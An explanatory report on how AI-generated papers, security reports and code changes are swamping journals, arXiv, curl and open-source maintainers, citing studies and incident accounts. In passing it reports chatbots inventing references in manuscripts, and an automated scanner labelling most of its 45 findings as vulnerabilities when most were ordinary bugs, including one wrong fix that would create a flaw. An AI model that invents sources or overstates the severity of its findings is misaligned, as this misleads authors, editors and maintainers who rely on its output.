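The study cannot show that AI made these papers worse. Among papers with equally readable abstracts, a score of 1 went with a 27-point higher chance of desk rejection than a score of 0. Editors more often rejected papers from teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language, whether or not those teams used AI. Once the researchers allowed for this, the difference fell to 19 points. When they compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant. Authors who rely heavily on AI may submit weaker papers anyway, or editors may be reacting to who the authors are. Gartenberg and colleagues point out that the explanation makes little difference to the journal, because its editors have to read the papers either way.

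Their claim that AI accounts for nearly all the growth is also less certain than it looks. They base it on submissions with little or no AI falling while every other group grew. But the same pattern would appear if regular contributors started running their drafts through a chatbot while submissions grew for some unrelated reason. The timing supports their explanation, though submissions were already rising before ChatGPT. A prestigious management journal is also an unusual case, and the conversations with other editors that the researchers mention are weak evidence that the same is true across science.

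### Output after adopting a language model

A much larger study, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), follows individual authors instead of a single journal. The team collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv, and SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. They left out core AI research so that the boom in that subject would not distort the results.

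To detect AI use, Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. They counted an author as having adopted AI from the first abstract that passed a threshold, then compared the change in that author's monthly output with the change for similar authors who had not adopted it. After adoption, output was 36.2% higher on arXiv, 52.9% higher on bioRxiv and 59.8% higher on SSRN.

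Output rose most among authors who probably had the most trouble writing in English. The researchers grouped authors by name and institution. They estimated that output rose 43% on arXiv and about 89% on the other two servers for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This fits the idea that the models of the time mainly sped up writing. Some of the added papers may therefore report good research that would otherwise have appeared later or in another language.

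The weak point is the date of adoption, because authors can only count as adopters once they post a paper. The method therefore tends to date adoption to a time when they are posting many papers. Suppose two researchers start using a chatbot on the same day, one with six papers nearly finished and the other at the start of a three-year project. The first will soon count as an adopter and seem to have become more productive, while the second may count as a non-adopter for years. Comparing authors with their own past removes permanent differences between them, but not the effect of a productive period that happens to coincide with adoption. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and do not claim to have shown that adoption caused the increase. The increase remained when they changed the detection method and threshold, although its size varied.

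### Polished prose as a sign of quality

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether complex writing is still a sign of good research. They measured complexity with a reversed Flesch score, which rises with longer words and sentences. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether each preprint from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The team found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR's 2024 conference. The scores are a useful second check because publication within 18 months is a crude measure that favours fields with fast journals. Promotional language showed the same reversal.

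The two studies interpret low Flesch scores in opposite ways: the Organization Science study treats them as a sign of bad writing, and the other as a sign of command of difficult material. Both find that AI-assisted text scores low, and dense prose is not now a sign of a good paper in either study, at least when a model helped write it.

Dense and confident writing may now mislead a moderator or editor with only a minute to spare, which is worse than if it were merely no longer a useful hint. Ginsparg, a co-author of the study, told Nature that even skimming the full text often fails to reveal slop, as *Flooded Zones Part 1* recounts. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to rely more on authors' reputations and institutions instead. That would hurt the researchers whom AI had helped with their English.

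The study's findings about what authors read are more encouraging. Adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and they cited slightly newer works that were no more famous than before. AI search may help explain this. Records of 246 million visits to arXiv papers show that after Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023, people arriving from Bing opened a wider range of documents than people arriving from Google. Hao and colleagues had found that scientists who use AI methods crowd into fewer topics, but using AI to find and write about earlier work may have a different effect.

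### More authors, better tools or stronger incentives?

By a rough calculation, the output gains from language models in 2023 and 2024 are too small to explain arXiv's recent growth by themselves. If submissions had kept growing at their earlier rate of about 10% a year, arXiv would have received about 24,700 in September 2026. If every author had also started using a language model after 2024 and produced 36% more because of it, the total would have been about 33,700, nearly 7,000 below the actual number. Many authors were already using one by 2024, so the real gap is larger. Either new authors arrived faster than before, or newer tools raise output by more than the old ones did.

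There is some evidence both for more authors and for more papers per author. Li and colleagues found that new authors accounted for nearly all the growth in computer science papers up to 2025. In October 2026, Boboris reported a sharp increase in monthly submissions per author across open repositories. Both findings can be right if output per author rose sharply only in the past year or so. New authors and AI are also not fully separate causes, because someone is counted as a new author even if they could publish a first paper only because a model helped write it.

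Researchers also need a reason to write more, so Gartenberg and colleagues looked at how business schools reward publication. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by how much they publish in a list of leading journals, which now includes Organization Science. Some schools' output in those journals then rose much more than others'. The researchers matched each of 48 schools with large increases to a school that had published about as much before 2005 but increased its output less. They then compared the two groups' submissions before and after ChatGPT's release.

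After ChatGPT, each responsive school sent the journal about 0.10 more papers a month than expected from its match, or a little over one a year. About 60% of the increase came from the 15–30% group, whose papers did as well with editors as human-written ones. Only 14% came from papers that were mainly AI-generated, and none came from papers with little or no AI. So the incentive seems to have produced more lightly assisted papers than slop. Excluding schools in mainland China and Hong Kong shrinks the total effect by a third and makes it statistically weak. Responsive schools may also have been expanding for other reasons, and the researchers describe their measure of incentives as noisy.

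### Results from older models

Most of this evidence concerns models that researchers have since replaced. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came later, as did tools that search and summarise literature on their own. Kusumegi and colleagues expect later effects to be much larger than the ones they measured. Their idea of what machine prose looks like also comes from GPT-3.5, which few authors would choose today.

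The Organization Science data run to February 2026, but authors also wrote most of those submissions with earlier models. Better models could weaken the link between heavy AI use and rejection, either by producing better papers or by writing prose that detectors miss. Gartenberg and colleagues thought in spring 2026 that even the latest AI could not write well enough for a strong journal. They also warned that, as models improved, a high AI score might no longer indicate a weak paper, and they recommended repeating the study often.

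## Does low-quality machine-written work limit itself?

Organization Science rejected seven in ten of its mainly AI-generated submissions without review. If authors learn that such papers are rarely published, they will probably stop submitting them, and slop could be only a temporary nuisance.

People produce slop for a reward, such as a publication or a payment. Readers learn to recognise it and stop taking it seriously. Journals reject it, and sponsors withdraw the reward, as curl's maintainers did when they stopped paying for reports of security flaws. Models also improve, so even careless users submit work with fewer mistakes.

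Whether this works depends on what the sender stands to gain or lose. Let a be the chance that a piece of slop gets in, R what acceptance is worth to the sender, c the cost of producing and submitting it, and P the penalty the sender can expect on average. Slop pays as long as

aR > c + P.

For slop to die out, busy readers must be able to recognise it with little effort, so that little of it is accepted. An empty paper must also earn its author less than a good one. Finally, submitting must cost something, or slop will be worth sending even if it is almost never accepted. If a publication is worth $1,000 to an author, and an AI system can write and submit a paper for $5, slop is profitable whenever more than one paper in 200 is accepted.

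Low-quality machine-written work sometimes takes little effort to recognize. In *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, the blogger hegemon looks back on three years as an associate editor of Security Studies, an international relations journal. In summer 2025, the journal received two or three times as many submissions as usual, and many were about computer science or internet security, which had little to do with its subject. The desk rejection rate rose to 75%, and the associate editors had only slightly more work than before.

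The people who submitted those papers lost very little, since they could send the same file to another journal. If every journal catches 90% of slop and judges independently, a slop paper sent to ten journals in turn has a 65% chance of being accepted by at least one. The journals pay for each attempt, and the sender pays almost nothing. *Manuscript submissions are up thats good right* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2025) assumes that a desk rejection costs a journal $20, and suggests that another five million junk manuscripts could be in circulation by mid-2027. Rejecting each of them once would cost $100 million, though both the $20 and the five million are guesses.

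Better models have not yet eliminated the errors either. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a study in The Lancet that screened about 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that do not exist. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he started the project after a chatbot added a fake reference to one of his own manuscripts and he missed it despite checking. The study found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. Fake references can become more common as more people use chatbots, even if each use produces fewer mistakes. The journal Cyberpsychology rejected 9% of its 2025 submissions over invented references, according to its *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025*, and the share looks similar in 2026.

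Invented references may well disappear as authors switch to AI search tools that retrieve real papers and check citations with ordinary code. The librarian Aaron Tay tested 100 references from such tools and found that the tools almost never invent a source. They do sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. An editor can find an invented reference with a quick search, but has to read the source to find a misused one. Better tools may therefore make slop harder to recognise.

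### When the reward is a line on a CV

The sponsor of a bug bounty can stop paying, but the rewards for a publication come from many universities, hospitals and funders, some of which count papers without reading them. Authors who are caught may also face few consequences. In Topaz's study, 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references had received neither a correction nor a retraction.

Papers based on public health data show how hard this kind of reward is to withdraw. One popular source is NHANES, a US government survey with a great many variables on people's health and diet. Arch Mainous, an editor at the publisher Frontiers, describes groups that correlate these variables with one another until they find a statistically significant relationship. A dataset with 100 possible causes and 50 diseases has 5,000 pairs to test. At the usual 5% threshold, about 250 will look significant even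 if no relationship is real. Each can become a paper with genuine data and standard statistics, and a referee who sees only that paper cannot tell how many other pairs the author tried.

In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) examined 36 health datasets and found signs that papers using nine of them were being mass-produced. Researchers published 7,655 papers using those nine datasets in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than expected from earlier trends. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a database of US public health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%, according to the GRADE Working Group's (2026) summary of the study. Some of the 11,577 additional papers may be good, but the similar titles suggest that many authors were filling in a template.

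Peter Degen and colleagues investigated who was behind one of these surges. They had noticed a sudden rise in citations to their own paper on a statistical method, mostly from authors in China who used the Global Burden of Disease, a database of estimates of illness and death worldwide. They checked 713 articles in full and compared the figures in 180 of them. *Paper mill or paper mine?* concludes that the rise did not come from a single paper mill, a business that sells authorship of mass-produced papers. Many authors seem to have worked independently with shared resources. One possible source of these resources is a company in Guangzhou that sells AI writing tools together with ready-made analysis code for public health databases. The researchers could not confirm this because more than 99% of the authors did not share their code.

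Publishers could blacklist a single paper mill, but they can't do much about thousands of independent authors who have bought the same recipe. If some of them give up, others will take their place as long as employers judge researchers by how many papers they publish.

To deter formulaic papers, the publisher Frontiers began requiring independent validation in July 2024 for health studies that use Mendelian randomisation, a method that uses inherited genetic differences to test whether one thing causes another. Submissions of this type fell by 61% in the first month and by more than 70% by September 2025, according to the publisher's own account, *Cutting through fast-churn science*. This is good evidence that authors respond when a type of paper no longer has a chance of being accepted, though some may have gone to other publishers.

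Others apparently moved to different data. A wave of NHANES papers followed, and in 2025 Frontiers extended the requirement to all papers based on simple queries of public data. *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026) reports that Frontiers then rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts on those grounds in a single year, over 3,000 of them based on NHANES. Thousands of authors were still submitting papers that the publisher had announced it would reject, presumably because trying took so little effort.

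The number of studies that search the US government's database of reported drug side effects grew from around 100 in 2021 to 600 in 2024. In July 2025 another journal, *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety*, stopped accepting them altogether instead of sorting good ones from bad (Retraction Watch, *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature*, 2025). The ban saves its editors a lot of work, but careful researchers who find a real safety signal this way must now publish elsewhere.

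### How slop can drive out good work

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to explain how bad goods can drive out good ones. Sellers know whether their cars are good but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Some owners of good cars won't sell at that price. The average car for sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

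Research has a similar problem when readers cannot recognise slop. Suppose a good paper is worth 10 to its readers and costs its author 6 in effort, while slop is worth nothing and costs 1. Readers who can't tell them apart give every paper the same credit, equal to the average paper's worth:

| Share of papers that are good | Credit per paper | Author's gain from a good paper | Author's gain from slop |
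|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| 70% | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 5% | 0.5 | −5.5 | −0.5 |

When good papers make up less than 60% of the total, they are no longer worth the effort, and their authors start to leave. Slop remains worth producing until the share of good papers falls below 10%. In this market, slop limits itself only after it has driven out nearly all the good work.

Producing slop brings no net gain if readers recognize 90% of it, because its average credit is then at most 1, no more than it takes to produce. But if senders can try ten journals for free, there is a 65% chance that at least one accepts it, and slop becomes worth producing again as long as readers still trust most papers.

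Low-quality work is also getting harder to recognise. Elisabeth Bik, a scientific integrity consultant quoted by 康, believes that experts can no longer tell real research from fake. Bik may be too pessimistic about specialists reading in their own field, but few editors have time to read every submission as a specialist would.

Akerlof's sellers could not prove that a car was good, but established researchers have a reputation. Readers can keep trusting these researchers while discounting everyone else, as in Kuhle's model. Good but unknown researchers would suffer most, because their papers would get as little credit as slop.

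### arXiv's new rules

Within seven months, arXiv made it harder for slop to be accepted and made submitting it more work and riskier. On 31 October 2025, its computer science section stopped considering review articles, which summarise a field, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, without documentation that they had passed peer review. The section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. 404 Media quotes arXiv's complaint about papers that were "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules, because moderators had always accepted such papers only at their discretion. The change gives moderators fewer papers to judge by shifting that work to journals and conferences.

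arXiv then tightened its rules for first-time authors. Until January 2026, they needed only an email address from a university or research institution to start submitting. Since 21 January, they have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. The astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

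In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers (FlowingData, 2026). A moderator must document the problem and the section chair must confirm it, and authors can appeal (TechYes, 2026).

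Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that an algorithm looks for suspect papers and that readers can report any it misses. He said all co-authors who agreed to be listed share responsibility. Dietterich had announced that, after a ban, authors could post only papers already accepted after peer review. Sigurðsson said this condition applies to some banned authors and typically ends after three such papers.

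The strict standard of evidence protects innocent authors. At arXiv's September volume, a detector that wrongly flagged just one human-written paper in a thousand could lead to false accusations over about 40 papers a month. By contrast, anyone can check whether a reference exists. But an author who deletes the chatbot's remarks and corrects the references can submit an equally empty paper without risking a ban. Sigurðsson acknowledges that detection tools don't stay useful for long, because AI systems change and authors adapt to whatever arXiv does.

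### Enforcement and newcomers

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports his reasons. Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues found nearly 150,000 invented references on four preprint servers in 2025, and estimated that thousands of manuscripts containing them would appear on arXiv each year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few cases, Richardson argues, authors would have little reason to start checking their references.

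Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin is more hopeful. Abalkina points out that research has plenty of rules but few ways of enforcing them, and that the ban is aimed mainly at paper mills.

The ban could work even if arXiv rarely used it, but mostly on people who depend on the server. Suppose checking a paper's references takes two hours, and losing arXiv for a year would set a researcher back the equivalent of 400 hours. Checking is then worthwhile if skipping it brings more than a one-in-200 risk of a ban. Someone who needs a single paper for a job application, perhaps a paper mill's customer, loses almost nothing from a year's ban. The ban therefore seems more likely to make regular users careful than to stop the people Abalkina has in mind. The endorsement rule may help stop them, since a banned author would need a new endorsement to return under another name.

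So far there is little sign that people who submit slop are giving up. In July, Sigurðsson reported that the number of papers held back for checking was rising even faster than the rejection rate. Monthly submissions to arXiv set a record in October, even though it had just limited each author to two a month. The October total includes good papers, and there might have been even more slop without the rules.

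Stricter endorsement also hurts able newcomers who don't know anyone in the field. *Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, argues that the requirement puts some groups at a structural disadvantage. The researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". Avasthi objects more broadly that open-science advocates who add filters whenever AI makes them nervous are unintentionally recreating journals.

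arXiv's long-standing defence of endorsement is that it costs far less than peer review, which helps keep the server free. People who fail to get one can still post papers on their own websites or submit them to journals. However, a personal website is a poor substitute in computer science, where, as Richardson points out, having a paper on arXiv can itself bring status.

The open letter proposes letting newcomers submit provisionally while arXiv reviews their work internally. That would be fairer, but moderators would have to read the papers that the endorsement rule is meant to save them from reading. A small quota of provisional submissions might be manageable, though it would help only the newcomers who got a place.

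### Competent, correct and minor papers

Andy Hall, a political scientist, had Claude Code replicate and extend one of Hall's earlier papers, on how voting by mail affects turnout and election results. The job took about an hour. hegemon thought the result looked like a typical published quantitative study, which specialists might read but hegemon never would.

Hall expects a single academic to be able to write thousands of empirical papers a year. hegemon thinks hundreds is more plausible, and expects most of them to be sound, narrowly useful and not very interesting. Editors would find such papers harder to reject than obvious slop. Readers who learn to ignore them will miss some useful results. A ban for submitting unchecked AI output doesn't apply to an author who checked everything.

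Employers could still change what they reward. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, wants medical schools and universities to stop encouraging researchers to publish so much. Bashir Al-Hashimi, in *Detection tools won’t save the scholarly record from the AI paper avalanche*, also calls for a change of culture. If hiring committees stopped counting papers, fewer people would write minor ones just to lengthen a CV. One of hegemon's readers hopes that careful thought will be rewarded more once anyone can mass-produce barely publishable papers.

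Committees would have to be careful about what they discouraged, because a replication that catches an error in an important study may look minor too. A researcher who wants to know the answer, regardless of credit, would still have reason to run another one-hour analysis.

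## What happens to software projects when machine-written reports and code are good?

Unlike most papers, an accurate security report cannot safely go unread. Within a few months, curl's small security team went from handling invented reports to a much larger number of accurate ones.

### From invented reports to accurate ones

Phones, cars, televisions and servers contain curl, and Stenberg estimates it has up to 30 billion installations. In April 2019 the project began paying a bug bounty, a reward for anyone who reported a genuine security flaw. Payments ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, as Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI*. By July 2025 the project had paid more than $90,000 for 81 flaws.

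By then the bounty was also attracting junk. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post on his blog, Stenberg counted about two reports a week, of which a fifth were AI slop. Many others were just as bad, though he couldn't tell whether a machine had written them. Only 5% of the year's reports had identified genuine vulnerabilities, down from about one in six in earlier years. He asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting to it. Banning them didn't work either, because they could open new accounts. A submission fee would probably have slowed them down, but he thought it too hostile for an open project.

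curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg had announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). It also moved its security reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. The early results were unclear. On 4 February, Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty might make little difference. In his weekly email of 12 February, he reported fewer submissions, but some slop had already reached the new inbox. On 1 March the project went back to HackerOne, still without rewards, after deciding that the move had been a mistake (*curl security moves again*, 2026).

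By late April, curl was receiving security reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *High-Quality Chaos*. In May the average passed one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. On one Thursday that month, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, about as many as curl had received in two months two years earlier. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them, and he wrote in *The pressure*, a post from that month, that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. In July the project accepted security reports only from customers with support contracts.

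The break did not last. curl's release of 14 October disclosed 24 vulnerabilities after a cycle of only six weeks. About ten new reports arrived each day over the following weekend and the days after. In late May, the team had forecast 55 published vulnerabilities for 2026. curl had published 45 by mid-September, and October's 24 and another 19 due on 9 December would bring the total to 88.

The project responded by asking people, since 26 October, to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, and by keeping only the more serious ones private. More than 90% of recent submissions are below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg acknowledges that each report will take as much work as before, but hopes that more people will share it. Public reports also let attackers read about a flaw before curl releases a fix.

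The second rule limits each curl contributor to two open pull requests at once, whether or not they use AI. The project introduced it to slow submissions, because AI-assisted pull requests had risen steeply over the previous month.

### Why not ignore them?

Some people who object to AI tell Stenberg to ignore any report that AI helped produce. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he answers that a real flaw leaves users exposed no matter how it was found. These reports are typically correct, though far too wordy, so he does not call them slop. Open-source projects usually have no legal duty to fix anything. But some curl developers sell support contracts that include secure releases, and customers buy the contracts because of the project's record.

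Dismissing only the minor flaws would not work either. Each confirmed vulnerability gets a public identifier (CVE), and reporters can appeal if a project refuses to issue one. Stenberg expects that if curl rejected a real vulnerability, another organisation would issue the CVE and curl would still have to do the work. Attackers can also run the same AI tools, so they may soon find a flaw that a project ignored.

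The July break shows that maintainers can at least postpone accurate reports. They got a month's rest, but any real flaws people would have reported in July stayed unfixed longer. The team also delayed its next release by two weeks to deal with the backlog.

Much of the pressure on maintainers comes from bugs being labelled as vulnerabilities. In September the security company Aisle sent curl 160 ordinary bugs it had found while searching for vulnerabilities. Most were genuine, and many came with patches. The maintainers chose which ones to fix and in what order, with no deadline. Had Aisle labelled them as vulnerabilities, the team would have had to assess all 160 ahead of its other work.

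### Did slop limit itself at curl?

By October, Stenberg considered slop practically gone from curl's security reports. People may have stopped submitting it because the project had removed the reward for reports, but AI models also improved over the same months and curl changed reporting platforms twice, so the timing alone cannot show which change mattered.

Several details suggest that better models, rather than the end of the bounty, caused most of the change. Slop was still arriving after the bounty ended. At Stenberg's talk in Brussels around that time, someone from a project that had never paid a bounty described a 600% increase in such reports. In April, in an informal poll on social media, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him that they too were getting more reports of higher quality. Those projects had certainly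 not all cancelled a bounty in February.

The bounty may still have mattered, since submissions fell just after it ended. A fair test would compare projects that kept paying with similar ones that stopped. The later surge shows that people will look for flaws in curl without being paid, perhaps for the credit or to help, now that finding one takes so little effort.

The maintainers did not get their time back when the slop ended, whatever the cause. In mid-2025, two reports a week with a 5% confirmation rate meant one real vulnerability every ten weeks, whereas seven reports a week at 15% means about one every week.

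### Anthropic's 45 findings

On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the most serious curl flaw in nearly three years. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. Tong had used OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding security flaws in open-source projects. curl's maintainers enrolled, and on 5 November they received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. The scanner rated one as medium severity and the rest as low, and it listed 23 ordinary bugs separately.

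Stenberg gives the team's verdicts on the 45 in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). He doesn't say how long they took, but an earlier estimate allows a rough calculation. In July 2025 he wrote that each report occupied three or four people, for anything from half an hour to three hours each. Suppose that each finding took 3.5 hours of work in total, or about an hour per person:

| Verdict | Findings | Estimated hours |
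|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 126 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 10.5 |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 3.5 |
| Total | 45 | 157.5 |

The total comes to about four weeks of full-time work for one person, or 32 hours for each confirmed vulnerability. The extremes of Stenberg's range would give totals of 68 and 540 hours. In slides from October 2026, he put the work at hours to days per report. But the team had reached a verdict on nearly all 45 reports within nine days, alongside its other work, so the highest totals are unlikely.

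On these assumptions, the four mistaken findings took 14 hours, so a scanner that never raised a false alarm would have saved less than a tenth of the work. The maintainers spent most of the hours on 36 real bugs that the scanner had mislabeled as vulnerabilities. With better labels, they could have treated those bugs like Aisle's 160, provided they trusted the labels enough not to check them.

Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the scanner's claimed vulnerabilities, compared with about 43% of reports earlier in 2026. The scanner might have looked better at classification a year earlier, because the team recently raised its standard and now rejects far-fetched flaws that it might once have accepted as low severity. The one completely wrong finding was more worrying, because it had the problem backwards and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

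Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part in the programme if the findings remain this trivial. Another 25 arrived in early December, all of low severity, and the team postponed them until after its release. But leaving would risk missing another serious flaw like the one the same scanner found in September, and nobody can tell in advance which batch will contain the next one.

### Why a correct report can take longer than a false one

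A maintainer can close a false report as soon as one essential claim proves wrong. When a report is correct, Stenberg has to confirm the problem, judge how serious it is, write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code, prepare a public advisory and discuss all this with the person who reported it. He also adapts each fix for older versions curl still supports, which took 55 patches in October.

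Judging how serious a bug is can be harder than confirming that it exists. Stenberg describes reports in which an AI model has found a strange sequence of settings that makes curl misbehave, but that no real application is likely to use. Such a report is technically correct, and the team has to decide whether the bug matters to anyone.

AI has made some of this work easier. Reports now often include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem, and sometimes a patch that is almost right. But the reports take longer to read, and one from December 2025 ran to 736 lines. Stenberg wants every reporter to begin with a short explanation written by a person. In his advice to reporters, he calls this a reality check, because a reporter who cannot explain the flaw in a few sentences has not understood it.

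The gap between finding flaws and fixing them extends far beyond curl. Anthropic keeps a public count of the vulnerabilities it has reported to open-source projects after human review. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 and knew of 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, it reported about 21 a day and learned of about three fixes a day. The share known to be patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number outstanding tripled to nearly 4,500. Some projects may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, so the real backlog is probably smaller.

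Scanning is quick even for very large collections of code. In August the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, scanned 230 code repositories in three days (*Security scanning at Foundation scale*, 2026). Its projects then had to work through the findings. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of one business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

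### How often do projects accept agents' code?

Maintainers can turn down a pull request more freely than a security report, because declining a new feature leaves the program no worse. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test changes with little supervision, now submit large numbers of pull requests. Most research on these pull requests uses AIDev, a collection of 932,791 of them from GitHub. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes the collection.

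Projects merge most of the changes that agents propose, but the rate depends on the agent and the sample. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 popular Python projects. Maintainers merged 77% of them, but the rate varied by agent, from 38% for Devin to 90% for OpenAI's Codex. Codex wrote nearly two-thirds of the pull requests, so the overall rate mostly reflects its results.

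Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, found a lower rate of 63% among 9,799 pull requests that had received human comments in popular projects (at least 500 GitHub stars). The rate was 54% for Devin and 71% for Codex. These figures don't rank the agents by ability, because some users check an agent's work before submitting it and others leave that to the project.

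Rejection is also weaker evidence of bad code than it seems. Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejected pull requests and found clear technical failures in only 36%. Another 31% were duplicates, abandoned, out of date or otherwise unsuitable, and the remaining third had no visible explanation. Still, agents seem to do somewhat worse than people on comparable work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than other pull requests by the same authors.

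Accepted agent code does not appear unusually faulty. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human ones, or less often. But developers mostly gave agents simpler work, such as documentation, tests, and updates to other software that the project uses. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, also found that acceptance was a poor guide to the code's quality after the merge.

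### How long do they wait, and who reads them?

Agents' pull requests are merged faster than people's, though by a smaller factor than before. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In May 2025, the median merged agent pull request had waited about 20 minutes, compared with about five hours for a human one. By early 2026, the medians were two to three hours for agents and eight hours for people. Both waits would be expected to grow as reviewers run out of spare time, but the study does not establish the cause. It also excludes unmerged pull requests, including any still waiting.

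Many early agent changes merged quickly because nobody reviewed them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding from 2025 data that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no record of human review. Agarwal and colleagues also found a rate above 50% in mid-2025, but it had fallen to about 12% of merged agent pull requests by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human pull requests. Projects seem to have become more careful with agents as they gained experience.

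In contrast, Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, found that merges without review rose by 31% as company teams adopted AI more heavily. Agarwal and colleagues studied public projects, so both findings may be right. The academic figures deserve more weight here because the researchers explain how they chose their sample and show how other reasonable choices would change the results.

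One such choice is how to count the person who ran the agent. The table shows who reviewed the merged pull requests in an average project over the whole period, including the early months when many agent changes went unread:

| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
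| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agent code gets more independent review than human code if the agent counts as the author and the person who ran it counts as an independent reviewer. If the agent counts as a tool, that person is checking their own work, and independent review is much rarer for agent code. The second reading seems more useful to a project's maintainers, who want to know whether anyone besides the contributor understands the change. GitHub records show only that someone took part, not how carefully anyone read the code.

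### Two very large changes

In November 2025 a contributor sent the maintainers of OCaml, a programming language, an AI-written change of more than 13,000 lines that would help programmers debug their code. The maintainers rejected it. Some of their objections would have applied even if all the code worked: they said that they had too few people to review so much code, that nobody had agreed on the design beforehand, and that some files named another developer as their author.

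Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes a change about 40 times as large. Sumner moved about 535,000 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

A brisk pace for careful review is 400 lines an hour. At that rate, one person would need 33 hours to read the OCaml change and about 1,340 hours, nearly eight months of full-time work, to read Bun's original code. One engineer clearly did not read the new version line by line in 11 days. OCaml's maintainers could have spent 33 hours on review if they had wanted the feature enough, but they would also have had to maintain the code for years.

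Bun had two advantages. Sumner leads the project, so the person who chose the risk was also responsible for the result. A port also has an unusually clear goal, because the new program should do what the old one did. Bun's tests are largely written in JavaScript and TypeScript, so they can run against either version. OCaml's maintainers had no earlier version of the feature to compare with, and part of their decision was whether the design was right.

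### What can replace line-by-line reading?

Tests are the most obvious substitute, since a computer can run thousands of them on every change. But they cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and a program with 30 on-off settings has more than a billion combinations. curl has an extensive test suite, and its developers also test it with random input and run several code analysers. These checks all missed September's serious flaw, which occurred only if a server paused an upload, sent part of a reply and cancelled the transfer while leaving the connection open, and the application then cleaned up in a particular order.

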